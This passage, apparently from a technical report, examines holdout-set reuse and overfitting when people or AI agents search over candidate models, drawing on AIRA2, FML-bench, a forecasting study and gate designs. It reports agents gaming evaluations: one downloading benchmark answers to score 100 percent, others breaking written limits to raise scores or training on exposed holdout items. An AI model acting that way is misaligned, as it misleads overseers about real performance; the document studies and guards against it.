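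Deleting old scores also isn't enough to prevent overfitting when each candidate builds on the last. The developer with 1,000 small changes needs to remember only the current model and its score, but every change that scored well by chance on the holdout set stays in the model and affects all later candidates.

To test for forgetting, an operator can go back to an early point in the run, replace one result with a different plausible one, and let the search continue. If the later candidates soon resemble the original ones, the search forgets. With a language model, each version needs several reruns, because the outputs vary even when the earlier results are the same. There seems to be no published estimate of λ for people or for agents.

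### Acting only on clear improvements

Blum and Hardt proved that their Ladder limits overfitting by revealing only clear improvements to the search. Analysts who see every score but act only on clear improvements would get much of the same protection. Mania and colleagues list this habit as a possible explanation for the lack of overfitting, but the evidence for it is indirect. The scores in the photo-quality competition were consistent with this habit but don't show how the contestants used the feedback.

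A program can follow this rule more reliably than a person, but many automated searches keep every gain, even gains of a few items out of 10,000. In the example of 1,000 small changes, each change affects only ten holdout items, so a rule that ignored gains below 20 items would have rejected every change and prevented any inflation.

A margin that adjusts to the disagreement rate works less well here. The parameter-free Ladder would require a gain of only about three items, because the two models differ on so few. About one change in six would pass, and the final score would still be about 8 points too high. When a search makes many tiny changes, a fixed minimum gain protects the holdout set much better.

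Breaking the rule does not always cause much damage. In the Covertype experiment, a gate that accepted any gain overstated the final improvement by less than half a point. The candidates' true quality differed by several points, so luck decided few of the choices. A long run of small adjustments to a nearly finished model would be a harder test.

### Recipes that fit in a few bits

The remaining explanation concerns the final model rather than the searcher's habits. If the model can be described in *b* bits, the counting argument used for a gate's transcripts gives a margin proportional to √(*b*/*n*). Choosing one of 10,000 candidates fixed in advance takes about 13 bits. Describing the majority vote of 1,000 random guesses takes 1,000 bits, one per guess to record whether the vote reverses it.

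Listing the millions of weights in a neural network would take far too many bits for a useful bound. Arora and Zhang instead count the bits in the instructions for training the model. These instructions don't need to include even the random starting weights, because researchers accept a training method only if it works for most random starts.

The length of the instructions depends on what the reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine a referee who knows everything discovered before the test set existed and nothing discovered since. They name their method after Rip van Winkle, who sleeps for years in the story. This referee understands "Train with momentum 0.9", because momentum, a way of smoothing the steps of training, is older than ImageNet. The instructions have to explain Batch Normalization in full, because it came later and may owe its popularity to good scores on the test set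 in question.

Let *p̂* be the measured error rate, *b* the length of the instructions in bits, and *C* the greatest length allowed. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate is at most *p*\*, the solution of

$$p^* = \hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2\; p^*(1-p^*)\,\big(b + \log_2(C/\delta)\big)}{n}}$$

The bound holds simultaneously for every model with instructions of up to *C* bits, so it doesn't matter how the search found the model.

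Arora and Zhang applied it to two ImageNet models, with *C* at 5,000 bits and δ at 5 percent. They counted one bit per character of English and used separate rules for equations and network diagrams. The errors are top-5 errors, the share of images whose correct label is not among the model's five best guesses.

| Model | Measured error | Referee knows AlexNet | Referee does not know AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
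| ResNet-152 | 4.49% | 426 bits, true error at most 7.39% | 729 bits, at most 8.49% |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29% | 362 bits, at most 8.08% | 741 bits, at most 9.55% |

The third column assumes that the 2012 test set did not influence AlexNet's methods, which is plausible because its developers worked on the 2010 data. Counting ten bits per English word instead raises the first bound for ResNet-152 from 7.39 to 7.89 percent. These bounds are much tighter than the usual adaptive ones, but the margin of about 3 points is still several times the measured difference between the two models. The method therefore shows that the ImageNet scores can't be mostly due to overfitting, but it can't confirm a one-point gain.

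The same formula gives the following margins for a gate whose latest model has a measured accuracy of 91 percent.

| Length of the instructions | Margin with 10,000 items | Margin with 50,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 3.1 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 bits | 4.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 400 bits | 9.3 points | 3.6 points |
| 1,000 bits | 16.3 points | 6.0 points |

At a private gate, the referee can know the whole starting pipeline if the team fixed it before using the holdout set. The instructions then only have to describe what changed.

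Agents may do well on this measure because they use well-known techniques that they can name in a few words. Bertran and colleagues tested this by compressing agents' strategies into short prompts, and most kept their performance. But some automated methods produce models that nobody can describe briefly. If a program keeps 300 small adjustments, the instructions must list all of them, and if it averages the weights of ten high-scoring models, they must explain how to rebuild each one. When a model is chosen as the best of 50 random starts, its settings may be easy to describe, but the referee would use new random numbers and wouldn't get the same lucky result.

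### Checking a pipeline

An operator can test for most of these properties with the gate's records, without fresh data. The records must include each candidate's result on each item and be stored where the search can't read them.

1. Measure agreement. Take a few hundred candidates at random and calculate the disagreement rate for each pair. Compare it with the rate for independent errors. Then measure how far each promoted model has moved from the model at the start of the run. If the task has many labels, count how many different answers the candidates give on the items where they disagree. If there are usually two, the gate has little more protection than a two-label task.
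2. Log the feedback that the search used. For each candidate, record which earlier results the search could read and which earlier candidates it built on. The log should show the smallest gain that the search kept, the oldest result that it used and the number of scored candidates that it merged into each promoted model. If the search saw only promotion decisions, the number of possible transcripts gives a margin. If it saw thousands of exact scores, there is no useful guarantee, and the case for the gate rests on the other two checks.
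3. Restate the gains as a brief recipe. Write down what changed since the start of the run, in as few words as possible. Give the recipe, the starting pipeline and the training data to a person or program that has seen no holdout results. Have them rebuild the model with new random numbers, and score it on the holdout set.

The operator can run a paired comparison of the rebuilt model and the starting model, which takes less data than estimating the rebuilt model's true performance. Suppose the recipe may name up to three settings, each with a value from a list of about 1,000 that the operator wrote down before the run. There are then about a billion possible recipes, or about 30 bits. Dividing an error budget of 5 percent among them leaves about 5 in 100 billion for each. If the two models differ on 5 percent of 10,000 items, the sign test requires a lead of about 1.5 points. If they differ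 on 2 percent, it requires about 0.9 points. A one-point gain can therefore pass only if the recipe is very short and the two models are very similar.

If the rebuilt model passes, deploying it is safer than deploying the one the search produced, because the pass is evidence only for the rebuilt model. A failure is harder to interpret, because the recipe may have left out something useful. The operator can add details and rebuild, but each added bit raises the required lead, and the budget must cover the longest recipe allowed. If the gain returns only with the original weights or random numbers, the operator should treat it as luck until the model repeats it on fresh data.

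## What happened when AI agents ran the search

The replications of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and the comparison of Kaggle scores all measured searches run by people. Since 2025, several research groups have let AI agents run the whole search and then scored the results on data the agents had not seen. Such an agent is a language model that repeatedly edits a training program, runs it and uses the score to choose what to try next. Most of these runs tested tens or hundreds of candidates on one holdout set.

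### Agents that score their own candidates

Researchers test these agents on MLE-bench, a set of past Kaggle competitions. The agent trains models on a competition's data and submits one set of predictions, which is ranked on the original leaderboard and may win a medal. It can't see the test labels, so it has to judge its candidates on validation data. Toledo and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this using AIRA-dojo, a framework for research agents. According to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), they found that choosing each run's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points.

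Overfitting explains only part of that gap. The best test score is also partly due to luck on the test items, which no selection method could match without looking at the test scores.

The earlier MLE-bench agents also searched using an unreliable score. Each agent split off its own validation data, wrote its own scoring code and reported its own result, so a candidate could look better than another because of a lucky split or a bug. Hambardzumyan and colleagues give an example from a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The agent's program stored the correct outcomes as text but set the scoring function to expect numbers, so the function returned a perfect error of zero for any predictions. A search that keeps the best score so far would promote this candidate, and no later one could beat it.

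Hambardzumyan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built an agent called AIRA2 that takes scoring away from the search. Before a run starts, the system splits the labelled data once, at random:

- 80 percent is training data, which the agent can read.
- 10 percent is a holdout set. A separate program scores every candidate on it, and the agent sees the score but not the labels.
- 10 percent is a selection set. The system uses it once the search is over, to choose the final submission.

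Eight workers, each with its own GPU, build new candidates from a shared pool of old ones. The search is strongly adaptive because it chooses which candidates to build on by rank. With 100 candidates in the pool, the ten best would supply nearly half of the starting points. About 15 percent of new candidates combine two old ones.

The tests covered 30 competitions, with three 72-hour runs on each. The table gives the average percentile rank, roughly the share of human entrants the agent would have beaten. The standard errors are about four points.

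| Version of the agent | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, with fixed and hidden scoring | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents split the data and score themselves | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed and hidden scoring, but each candidate starts from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that fixed and hidden scoring improved performance by 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 points after 72, although the averages in their results table show gains of 15.0 and 19.7. When the agents scored themselves, performance peaked early and then declined, as in earlier work, though at the times in the table the decline looks more like a stall. With fixed and hidden scoring, performance kept rising to the end.

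The remaining gap to the best possible choice, the candidate with the highest test result, was about 4 percentile points after 24 hours and slightly less after 72 hours. Some of that gap must again be due to luck on the test items.

### Noise or overfitting

Earlier researchers blamed overfitting for the decline in long runs, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame noise and inconsistent scoring. When they chose the final submission by its holdout score, test results improved throughout the run, whereas overfitting to the holdout set should have made them worsen. Choosing on the selection set, which the search had never used, made only a marginal difference, though it should have worked much better if the search had overfitted the holdout set.

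The second observation is weaker than the first. A selection set can only be used to choose among the candidates that the search produced, so it can't undo any influence the holdout set had on the search. The experiment also fixed the split, hid the labels, took scoring away from the agent and separated the final choice from the search, so the 13 to 20 points reflect the combined effect of all four changes. Even so, a steady rise in test results is hard to reconcile with serious overfitting.

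The third row of the table shows how the search did without adaptive reuse. The eight workers never saw earlier candidates or their scores, so the holdout set couldn't shape the search. After 72 hours, this version was almost 11 points behind the full system. Letting the search build on its results lost at most about 4 points, the gap between the final choice and the best possible one. Withholding all results to protect the holdout set would therefore have done more harm than good here.

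The number of candidates tested matters here, but the paper does not give it. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent that waits for each experiment to finish tests about 1 to 20 candidates a day on compute-heavy tasks. At that rate, eight workers would test between 24 and 480 in 72 hours. They warn that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power.

Hidden scoring also doesn't stop an agent from getting information by another route. In a second test, AIRA2 worked on 20 research tasks and beat the best published result on 11 of them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues then read the code and found that six of the 11 results were clean, while five relied on contaminated data or some other unfair advantage. The agent had internet access, and nobody had told it to cheat. In one run on a finance question-answering task, it downloaded the answers from a public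 code repository, built a lookup table and scored 100 percent, compared with a published best of 78 percent. The clean results came mostly from tasks where the agent had to train a model from scratch, such as predicting the properties of molecules.

### Gaps over a few hundred candidates

Other studies fixed the scoring from the start and measured the gap directly. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, such as learning from very few labels or reducing bias in a classifier. All the agents used GPT-5.4, and the same program ran their experiments. Each agent attempted each task three times, for a total of 324 runs with 100 scored steps each. The agents saw only their scores on the holdout set. At the end of each run, the program took the candidate with the best measured score and tested it once on separate data.

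Zou and colleagues express every improvement as a share of the distance between the worst and best possible results. For accuracy, an improvement of 0.05 is five percentage points. The agents' average improvement on the separate data ranged from 0.13 to 0.19. The average gap between the improvement on the holdout set and on the separate data ranged from 0.025 to 0.045, or between an eighth and three-tenths of the progress made.

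The gap is an absolute difference, so it can make overfitting look larger than it is. A candidate that did better on the separate data than on the holdout set adds to the gap just as one that did worse does, so two random samples would show a gap even if the search had fitted nothing. The scale also hides some failures, because it records a candidate that ended up below the starting model as a zero. The figures give a rough idea of how far a measured improvement can be from the real one after 100 steps, but they don't show how much of the difference the search caused.

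One of the six agents, Autoresearch, keeps any change that raises the measured score and discards the rest, like a promotion gate with no margin. In theory this rule does worst, because it accepts every gain that is due to luck, but over 100 steps it did little visible harm. Autoresearch's average improvement was 0.192, compared with 0.193 for the best and most elaborate agent, and its average gap of 0.033 was in the middle of the range. Similarly, in the REUSE experiment on forest plots, gates that accepted any gain still ended with good models despite making many false promotions.

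Two results suggest that longer runs might go differently. Autoresearch reached its best score at step 91 of 100 on average, so it was still accepting changes when the run ended. It also did much worse when improvements were hard to find, falling from first place to sixth on the half of the tasks where most changes failed to help. Zou and colleagues think this is because it discards any candidate that isn't an immediate improvement, including ones that might have led to improvements later. Selection by luck could also have contributed, because an incumbent with a lucky score is harder to beat and a larger share of promotions are false when real improvements are rare. The study did not test for that. Improvements are also likely to become hard to find in a long search, once it has used up the easy ones.

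Bertran and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. They gave Claude Opus agents eight datasets. The tasks involved census and gene data, images, text, image generation and predicting which of two answers people prefer. The holdout sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 items, except in the language-modelling task, where the holdout had 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each dataset they also set aside a second set of the same size. In most cases the split was random, so a gap between the scores on the two sets could not come from a change of population. The agents saw exact scores and ran for up to several hundred iterations on each task. On all eight datasets, the scores on the two sets stayed close throughout.

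In those runs, the agents beat their own best score only 41 times across the eight datasets, between four and eight times on each. An agent that accepts so few changes has few chances to accept one that scored well by luck. Bertran and colleagues had told the agents only to try a range of approaches and choose among them by score.

### A holdout set of 65 forecasts

The gaps were much larger in a study with far less data. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, had an agent try to combine survey predictions of euro area growth from 23 forecasters into one better prediction. The simple average of the forecasts is notoriously hard to beat. The agent could edit only one program, and a fixed scoring program measured its error on 65 quarterly forecasts from late 2000 to the end of 2016. A log recorded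 every attempt.

Shin ran the search three times, for 661 experiments in total. He put together the data for 2017 to 2025, another 36 quarters, only after the searches had finished, so the agent's files contained no copy of it. The table shows how much smaller the error was than the simple average's. The last row is the best of the original study's methods that average at most six forecasters.

| Method | Experiments | 2000–2016, used in the search | 2017–2025, fresh data | Fresh data without 2020 |
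|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 232 | 14.2% | 5.5% | 13.9% |
| Run 2 | 228 | 49.0% | 18.9% | 26.1% |
| Run 3 | 201 | 19.2% | −8.9% | −16.5% |
| Best average of up to six | – | 4.6% | 2.6% | 6.8% |

All three runs clearly beat the simple average on the search data. On the fresh data, runs 1 and 2 each kept about two-fifths of their advantage, and run 3 did worse than the simple average. The mean advantage of the three runs fell from 27 percent to 5 percent. Promoting only the best run would have worked, since run 2 led on both datasets. Promoting every run that beat the simple average on the search data would have put run 3 into service. Run 3 had also scored better than run 1 on that data.

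Even the successes are uncertain. With only 36 quarters of fresh data, several of them in a pandemic, none of the three runs was significantly better than the simple average. The economy also changed after 2016, which may explain part of the lost advantage. This explanation fits Run 3 least well, because leaving out 2020 made its result worse. Shin adds that, as in any test on past events, the language model behind the agent may have read about the period in its training data, even though the agent's files did not include the fresh data. He therefore calls the result on the fresh data a guardrail and not a proof.

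This study tested no more candidates than the others, and the agent could not see future data or change the scoring. The difference was the holdout set, which had 65 items. Because neighbouring quarters resemble each other, it held less information than 65 independent items would. With so few items, 200 attempts are plenty to find a method that scores well by chance.

The agent's instructions were to find a better way of setting two tuning values in one particular method, and not to combine that method with others. The log shows that all three runs began with the tuning but drifted away from it when gains became harder to find. Run 2 ended with a different method, which ranks the forecasters and corrects their bias. Run 3 stayed closest to the original method and did worst on the fresh data. In every run, the agent kept to the limits that the scoring program enforced, but it broke the limits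 written in prose when doing so improved the score. An operator who wants to restrict a search, for example to keep its candidates similar, should write the restriction into the program that accepts candidates.

### One bit of feedback per candidate

Decision-only feedback gives a strong guarantee, but nobody knew in advance how much it would slow an agent down. Bertran and colleagues repeated the eight tasks with their one-bit gate. Each run allowed at most 50 candidate submissions and stopped after seven improvements. They ran each version of the experiment three times per dataset.

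On all eight datasets, the agents with one-bit feedback did as well on the separate data as those that saw exact scores, or slightly better. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between different kinds of strategies, whose effects were large enough to detect from yes-or-no feedback. On this evidence, hiding the scores does very little harm early in a project.

The agents' training data and logs help explain why. An agent that gets no score from the gate can still see how its model behaves in training, and that can be enough to judge a near miss. AIRA2 describes an example from a competition on the properties of molecules. After one change lowered the score, the agent saw in the training log that the model had used only 15 minutes of a possible nine hours and was still improving, so it trained a larger version for longer. The result won a medal that no other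 reported agent had won. A gate with decision-only feedback would have rejected the first attempt but would not have stopped the agent from building on it.

Because the limits of 50 submissions and seven improvements were set beforehand, the counting argument gives margins that hold whatever the agents did. With the tighter version of the bound, the margins on the five classification tasks ranged from ±0.6 to ±2.5 points. The final film-review sentiment model scored 94.3 percent on 20,000 items, with a margin of about one point, and the final CIFAR-10 model scored 93.9 percent on 5,000 items, with a margin of about 2.5 points. Margins of this size are narrow enough to confirm that the last model was better than the first, but too wide to confirm a half-point gain from a single promotion.

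### Rebuilding the winner from 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues also tested the idea that good strategies are short, which is one explanation for why benchmarks survive reuse. The test works with agents because a new copy of an agent remembers nothing of the earlier run:

1. One agent searches with full access to the scores.
2. A second agent reads the record of the search and describes the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens. Other agents check the description for gaps.
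3. A third agent gets the description and the training data, but no scores and none of the first agent's code, and trains a model.

They did this for each of the 41 improvements, and the rebuilt model matched the original in 38 cases. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Allowing 64 tokens also gave 38 matches. For one language model, the agent had made about 30 choices that differed from the usual settings, and five separate agents rebuilt it from 16-token descriptions without losing performance. With eight tokens the results were much worse, because the description had no room for the batch size and two details of the network. An agent with a blank description did only about as well as the first agent's first attempt, so the short descriptions did contain what the search had found.

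"Matched" is defined loosely here, however. A rebuilt model passed unless the original's score was more than 5 percent higher in relative terms, so a rebuilt model at about 89.5 percent accuracy would match an original at 94. On two of the tasks, even a blank description would have met this criterion. Agents given one averaged 79.2 percent on the census data and 91.1 on the film reviews, while the one-bit searches ended at 81.9 and 94.3. The criterion was a meaningful test on the gene data, where agents with blank descriptions averaged 61.8 percent and the search reached 74.9.

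So the result supports the general claim that agents find strategies that another agent can carry out from a short note. It is weak evidence about whether a one-point gain would survive. The formal guarantee cannot confirm a gain that small either. With 100,000 possible tokens, a 32-token description gives a margin of about 14 points on 10,000 items. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, while the agents wrote in a narrow technical shorthand.

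### Agents that could read the items

To check that their test could detect overfitting, Bertran and colleagues tried to cause it. They put the holdout items and their labels in the agents' workspace, and told the agents that their only objective was to maximise the score and that earlier agents had done very well. On five tasks they also shrank the holdout set, to as few as 200 items for CIFAR-10, and on two they added wrong labels.

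The agents trained on the holdout items. Some mixed them into the training data, some used them for a last round of training, and some switched to training only on them halfway through. In 38 of the 102 improvements the agents recorded, the measured score was more than 10 percent better, in relative terms, than the score on separate data. The two scores moved together early in a run. Once an agent began training on the holdout items, its measured score kept rising while its score on separate data stalled or fell.

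In the reproduction test, this time with descriptions of 128 tokens, an agent had only the description and the training data. It could not reproduce the inflated scores of any of the 38 overfitted models, so the test flagged them all. The test also flagged 6 of the other 64 models.

This result is promising, but the conditions were narrow. The 38 cases were defined by gaps above 10 percent, and the test ignores any loss smaller than 5 percent, so it would miss a model that had gained one point from luck. False alarms matter more in ordinary use than they did here, where more than a third of the models were overfitted. If only 1 promoted model in 100 were overfitted, the same error rates would produce about nine false alarms for each true one. A failed reproduction would then be a good reason to check the agent's code, but not to reject the model outright.

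The agents in this experiment also had an easier job than a search that sees only scores, because they could train on the holdout items. That is leakage, and one careless file permission is enough to allow it. A search that slowly accumulates lucky changes through the scores would produce a model that fails on fresh data for a different reason and by a smaller amount. Nobody has shown that failed reproduction detects this kind of overfitting, though there is some reason to expect it would, at least for a model built from hundreds of small changes, too many to list in a short description.

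The same language model, on mostly the same tasks, overfitted badly when it could read the evaluation items but not noticeably when it could only submit models to a scoring program. In the ordinary runs, the items were absent from the agent's workspace, so keeping them hidden did not depend on the agent following a rule.

### From hundreds of candidates to thousands

Outside the experiment on forest plots, where a run could test 1,600 candidates, nearly all this evidence comes from runs that tested between 50 and a few hundred. Automated research already operates at a larger scale. Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once in September 2026. That figure doesn't measure how many candidates were scored on any one holdout set, but it shows how quickly a large number could be tested against a shared gate.

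Suppose each of 30,000 agents sent one candidate to a gate with 10,000 items. If all the candidates were fixed in advance and had a true accuracy of 90 percent, luck would add only about 1.2 points to the best score. If the candidates were random guesses on a coin-flip task and the agents shared their scores, a majority vote based on those scores would reach about 92 percent on the gate, though its true accuracy would be 50 percent. The amount of overfitting therefore depends largely on how far the agents use each other's results, and studies of a few hundred candidates can reveal little about this effect. With 300 candidates, a majority vote on the same kind of task could add about 2.5 points on a gate of 50,000 items and about 8 points on one of 5,000. On the larger gates, even a deliberate attempt to overfit would have been unlikely to produce a large gap between gate score and true accuracy.

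The case for taking the scoring away from the agents should be even stronger with thousands of candidates. If a bug like the one that returned a perfect score affects 1 candidate in 1,000, a run of 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of hitting it, and a run of 10,000 almost certainly will. The bug only has to occur once, because the faulty candidate then stays at the top. The finding about item access also carries over, because one agent that trains on the holdout items and reports success is enough to mislead every agent that copies from it.

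The margins for one-bit feedback also extend to larger searches, because they grow slowly with the number of candidates. With 5,000 items, the simple form of the bound gives a margin of 4.7 points for the seventh improvement in 50 submissions and 7.4 points for the seventh in 10,000.

It is less certain that agents will keep searching well with so little feedback. The one-bit runs ended after at most 50 submissions, when improvements were still several points each. After thousands of candidates, most of the remaining improvements may be worth a few tenths of a point. An agent would learn almost nothing about changes that small from a single bit or from an exact score on 10,000 items.

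Of these findings, the small gaps in runs with exact scores are the least safe to extrapolate to longer searches. The agents of Bertran and colleagues accepted only four to eight improvements per task, and the lucky part of a score grows with each one accepted. Autoresearch was still accepting changes at its ninety-first step, so an agent like it might accept hundreds in a run of thousands. The closest evidence of a trend comes from AIRA2, where the gap to the best possible choice shrank slightly when the running time increased from 24 to 72 hours, which roughly triples the number of candidates. That is encouraging, but going from 300 candidates to 10,000 is a more than 30-fold increase, and no study has run the same search on the same holdout set at both sizes.

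Descriptions may not stay short, since describing a model that has been through 10,000 rounds of small adjustments might mean listing many of them. An operator can watch for this during a run by asking a fresh agent to rebuild every tenth promoted model from a description of fixed length, though this takes some extra training. If the rebuilt models fall further behind the originals as the search goes on, the newer gains depend on details that the description leaves out, and the newer promotions are the ones to check first on fresh data.

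## Splitting, refreshing and retiring holdout data

To check promotions on fresh data, an operator has to keep some labelled data out of the search and collect more as it gets used up. Models can't train on the items kept for testing, so it matters which decisions need untouched data.

### Three sets for three jobs

A single holdout set often does three jobs: it tells the search what to try next, picks the best candidate found, and shows whether that candidate is really better than the incumbent. Doing one job makes the data less reliable for the next. To avoid this, the operator can divide the labelled data not used for training into three parts:

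- The search set guides the search, which can score anything on it and see exact scores.
- The selection set chooses among finalists. It is the gate's holdout set, and the operator uses it only for a shortlist that did well on the search set.
- The audit set confirms promotions. The operator scores a candidate on it once, after it has passed the gate and before it goes into service.

The search set protects the other two sets because the search doesn't need to query them, but its own scores soon stop being evidence of how well a candidate works on new data. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents that operate computers, a coding agent looked for a way to estimate a model's score on 107 tasks from only 32 of them. The agent had results from six models and saw only its error on those, which fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01 over 34 candidate methods. On a seventh model,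 held out from the search, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00 points. One model is too few to measure the true error precisely, but the improvement clearly did not carry over to it.

The selection set protects against choosing a candidate that did well on the search set by luck. It can be fairly small because the correction for repeated tests only has to cover the shortlist. *Hard to Fool* (2026), which describes an automated search for trading strategies, divides its 5 percent error allowance by the number of strategies on the shortlist, not the number tried. To detect a one-point gain when two models disagree on 5 percent of items, a gate needs about 8,400 items for a shortlist of 20 and about 16,000 for all 10,000 candidates. In the AIRA2 experiments, a separate selection set made only a marginal difference once the scoring was hidden, so an operator who is short of data should give up this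 set first.

The audit set protects against problems the other two sets miss, such as a finalist that scored well by luck or a search that has gradually overfitted the selection set. It works only if nobody uses its results to guide the search. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has agents choose training data for language models and keeps the held-out results away from them. If those results guide a revision, they count as search feedback, and the revised version needs a new held-out evaluation. *Hard to Fool* enforces a similar rule in software. The program writes a permanent receipt before it opens the final data, and the data counts as used even if the program then crashes. Without such a record, someone could stop an audit that was going badly and run it again.

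None of this helps if the sets share items. The research agents in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) never had access to the test set, but in one astronomy dataset, 26.7 percent of the test galaxies also appeared in the original research data because the sources overlapped. Excluding those galaxies did not meaningfully change the results, but the overlap could easily have mattered. The operator should check the sets for shared items before the run and put all the items from each customer or patient in the same set.

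### The price of fresh data

The formula that gave 16,000 items for 10,000 candidates also gives the number of items an audit needs. With fewer tests sharing the error budget, the threshold falls from 4.42 standard errors to 2.58 for ten promotions and 1.645 for a single test. The table is again based on a 5 percent disagreement rate and a 90 percent chance of detecting a one-point gain.

| What the operator tests on fresh items | Error allowed per test | Items per test | Items in total |
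|---|---|---|---|
| One promotion | 5% | 4,300 | 4,300 |
| Ten promotions, 5% error in all | 0.5% | 7,400 | 74,000 |
| 10,000 candidates, 5% error each | 5% | 4,300 | 43 million |
| 10,000 candidates, 5% error in all | 0.0005% | 16,000 | 160 million |

At two seconds per label, one person could label the 74,000 items in about a week. Labeling the 43 million would take about 12 years, and around 500 worthless candidates would still pass. Fresh data is therefore practical for promotions but not for candidates, so the gate can screen the 10,000 candidates on reused data and the operator can save fresh items for the few that pass.

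The budget has to count every audit, including the failed ones. A team that planned for ten audits and has used them all should stop promoting models until it has new data and a new error budget. Smaller gains also require much more data. Detecting a half-point gain takes four times as many items as detecting a one-point gain, or about 300,000 for ten promotions.

If the operator labels only the items on which the two models disagree, an audit of 7,400 items on a two-label task needs only about 370 labels. The operator still has to collect all 7,400 items, and can't measure either model's overall accuracy from the partly labelled set.

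A single audit set can also serve all ten audits if the search receives only a pass-or-fail result for each candidate. Ten such results allow at most 1,023 different comparisons, and dividing the 5 percent error among them raises the required size of the set to about 13,400 items, less than a fifth of 74,000. This works only if no other information leaks from the set during the run and the population stays the same.

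Collecting new items for each audit removes most of that risk. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) divides its error budget among candidates and requires that each candidate be final before anyone collects its audit sample. A model can't have trained on items that did not exist when it was finished. A compromise that needs fewer new items is to reuse one audit set for most promotions and collect new items only for those that would do the most harm if mistaken.

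### What the split costs in training data

Hambardzumyan and colleagues held back 20 percent of the labelled data for AIRA2's search and selection sets, while the agents they compared it with could use all of it. How much holding back data hurts performance depends on how fast the models improve with more data, which an operator can estimate by training one model on half the data.

Suppose the operator has 100,000 labelled items and doubling the training data cuts the error rate by a tenth. A search set of 10,000 items, a selection set of 8,400 and an audit set of 13,400 leave about 68,000 for training. A model that would have a 10 percent error rate if trained on all the data would then have an error rate of about 10.6 percent. That loss of about 0.6 points is more than half the one-point gain the gate is meant to detect.

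The operator can recover most of it by retraining the chosen candidate on everything except the audit set, then auditing the retrained model. The error rate falls to about 10.2 percent. Before testing its selected models, *DiscoveryAgent* similarly retrained them on all the data the agents had been given. But a model trained on the search and selection sets will score too high on them, so if it became the incumbent, it would block better candidates. Retraining on these sets therefore makes most sense when the operator is about to replace them.

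With only a few hundred items, a three-part split may be impossible or nearly useless. *Strategist* (2026), in which an AI agent improves reasoning strategies, usually splits 300 development items into three sets of 100 and has a separate test set of about 200. If two models disagree on 5 percent of 100 items, they differ on about five, and a candidate no better than the incumbent would win all five about 3 percent of the time. *VeRO* (2026), a study of agents that improve other agents, had 198 items for one task. It kept 100 for the final test and used the other 98 both to guide the search and to choose the winner. The paper acknowledges the risk of overfitting, but the 100 untouched items still give a fair score for the winner.

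### When to replace a set

Before the run starts, an operator should write down the conditions for replacing a holdout set, because a team whose candidate has just failed can easily blame the data.

A holdout set can be retired after a fixed number of uses. The ease.ml/ci system of Renggli and colleagues counts how many models it has tested and emails the operator for a new set when the count reaches the limit. With one new model a day, a set limited to 32 tests lasts about a month. They suggest replacing the set after every pass when the gate accepts only large milestones, such as ten-point gains, and allowing a fixed number of tests when it accepts small, frequent improvements. An automated search with thousands of candidates should limit promotions instead, since a rejection gives the search so little information.

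Another is a limit on the smallest improvement the gate can detect. Under REUSE, the smallest detectable improvement grows from 0.9 to 3.2 points on 10,000 items after 1,000 rounds and ten promotions. Once it exceeds the gains the team still expects, the gate will reject nearly everything, and more searching wastes computing time.

A new holdout set resets the count of possible histories but should not reset the error budget. If ten successive sets each have a 5 percent chance of a false promotion, the chance of at least one is about 40 percent. Dividing the 5 percent among the ten sets raises the number of items each set needs by only about 15 percent. However, replacing sets too often wastes items. By the REUSE formula, ten sets that each serve 100 rounds and one promotion need about 18,000 items each, or 180,000 in total, whereas a single set of about 100,000 could serve the whole run.

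The remaining condition is a failed audit. One failure isn't enough reason to replace the selection set, because some lucky passes are normal. If a team estimates from the log that three in ten passes are due to luck, it should expect about three failures in ten audits on average, and six or more only about 5 percent of the time. It could therefore decide in advance to replace the selection set after six failures in ten. A team should stop using any set as soon as it learns of a leak, regardless of the audit results.

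### Reusing the old set and comparing scores

A retired set is still useful because its labels remain correct. Renggli and colleagues release the old holdout set to developers, who can use it to compare new models. In a three-part split, every set can move down one place. New items become the audit set, the old audit set becomes the selection set, the old selection set becomes the search set, and the old search set joins the training data. Items should never move the other way, and the operator needs a record of which models have trained on which items. The incumbent passed its audit on what is now the selection set, so its score there may be slightly inflated by chance.

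Scores from the old and new sets are not directly comparable, even if both sets come from the same population. At 90 percent accuracy and 10,000 items per set, the difference between one model's scores on the two sets has a standard error of about 0.4 points. If the operator joins the two series of scores, a lucky draw of items can look like several months of progress.

It is better to keep runnable copies of the old models. When the holdout set changes, the operator scores the incumbent and a range of older models, including weak ones, on the new set. The gate then compares each candidate with the incumbent's new score. Anyone measuring progress over a year can compare this year's model with last year's on the same items.

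Replacing a test can change an agent's score and rank even if the agent stays the same. In June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced one of the coding tests in its index for coding agents. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI's Codex agent with the GPT-5.5 model rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. When the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, moved its dashboard to a new coding benchmark, it tested all the models with the same setup, as described in its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The new scores are therefore comparable with each other, but not with the old ones.

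### Benchmarks renewed on a schedule

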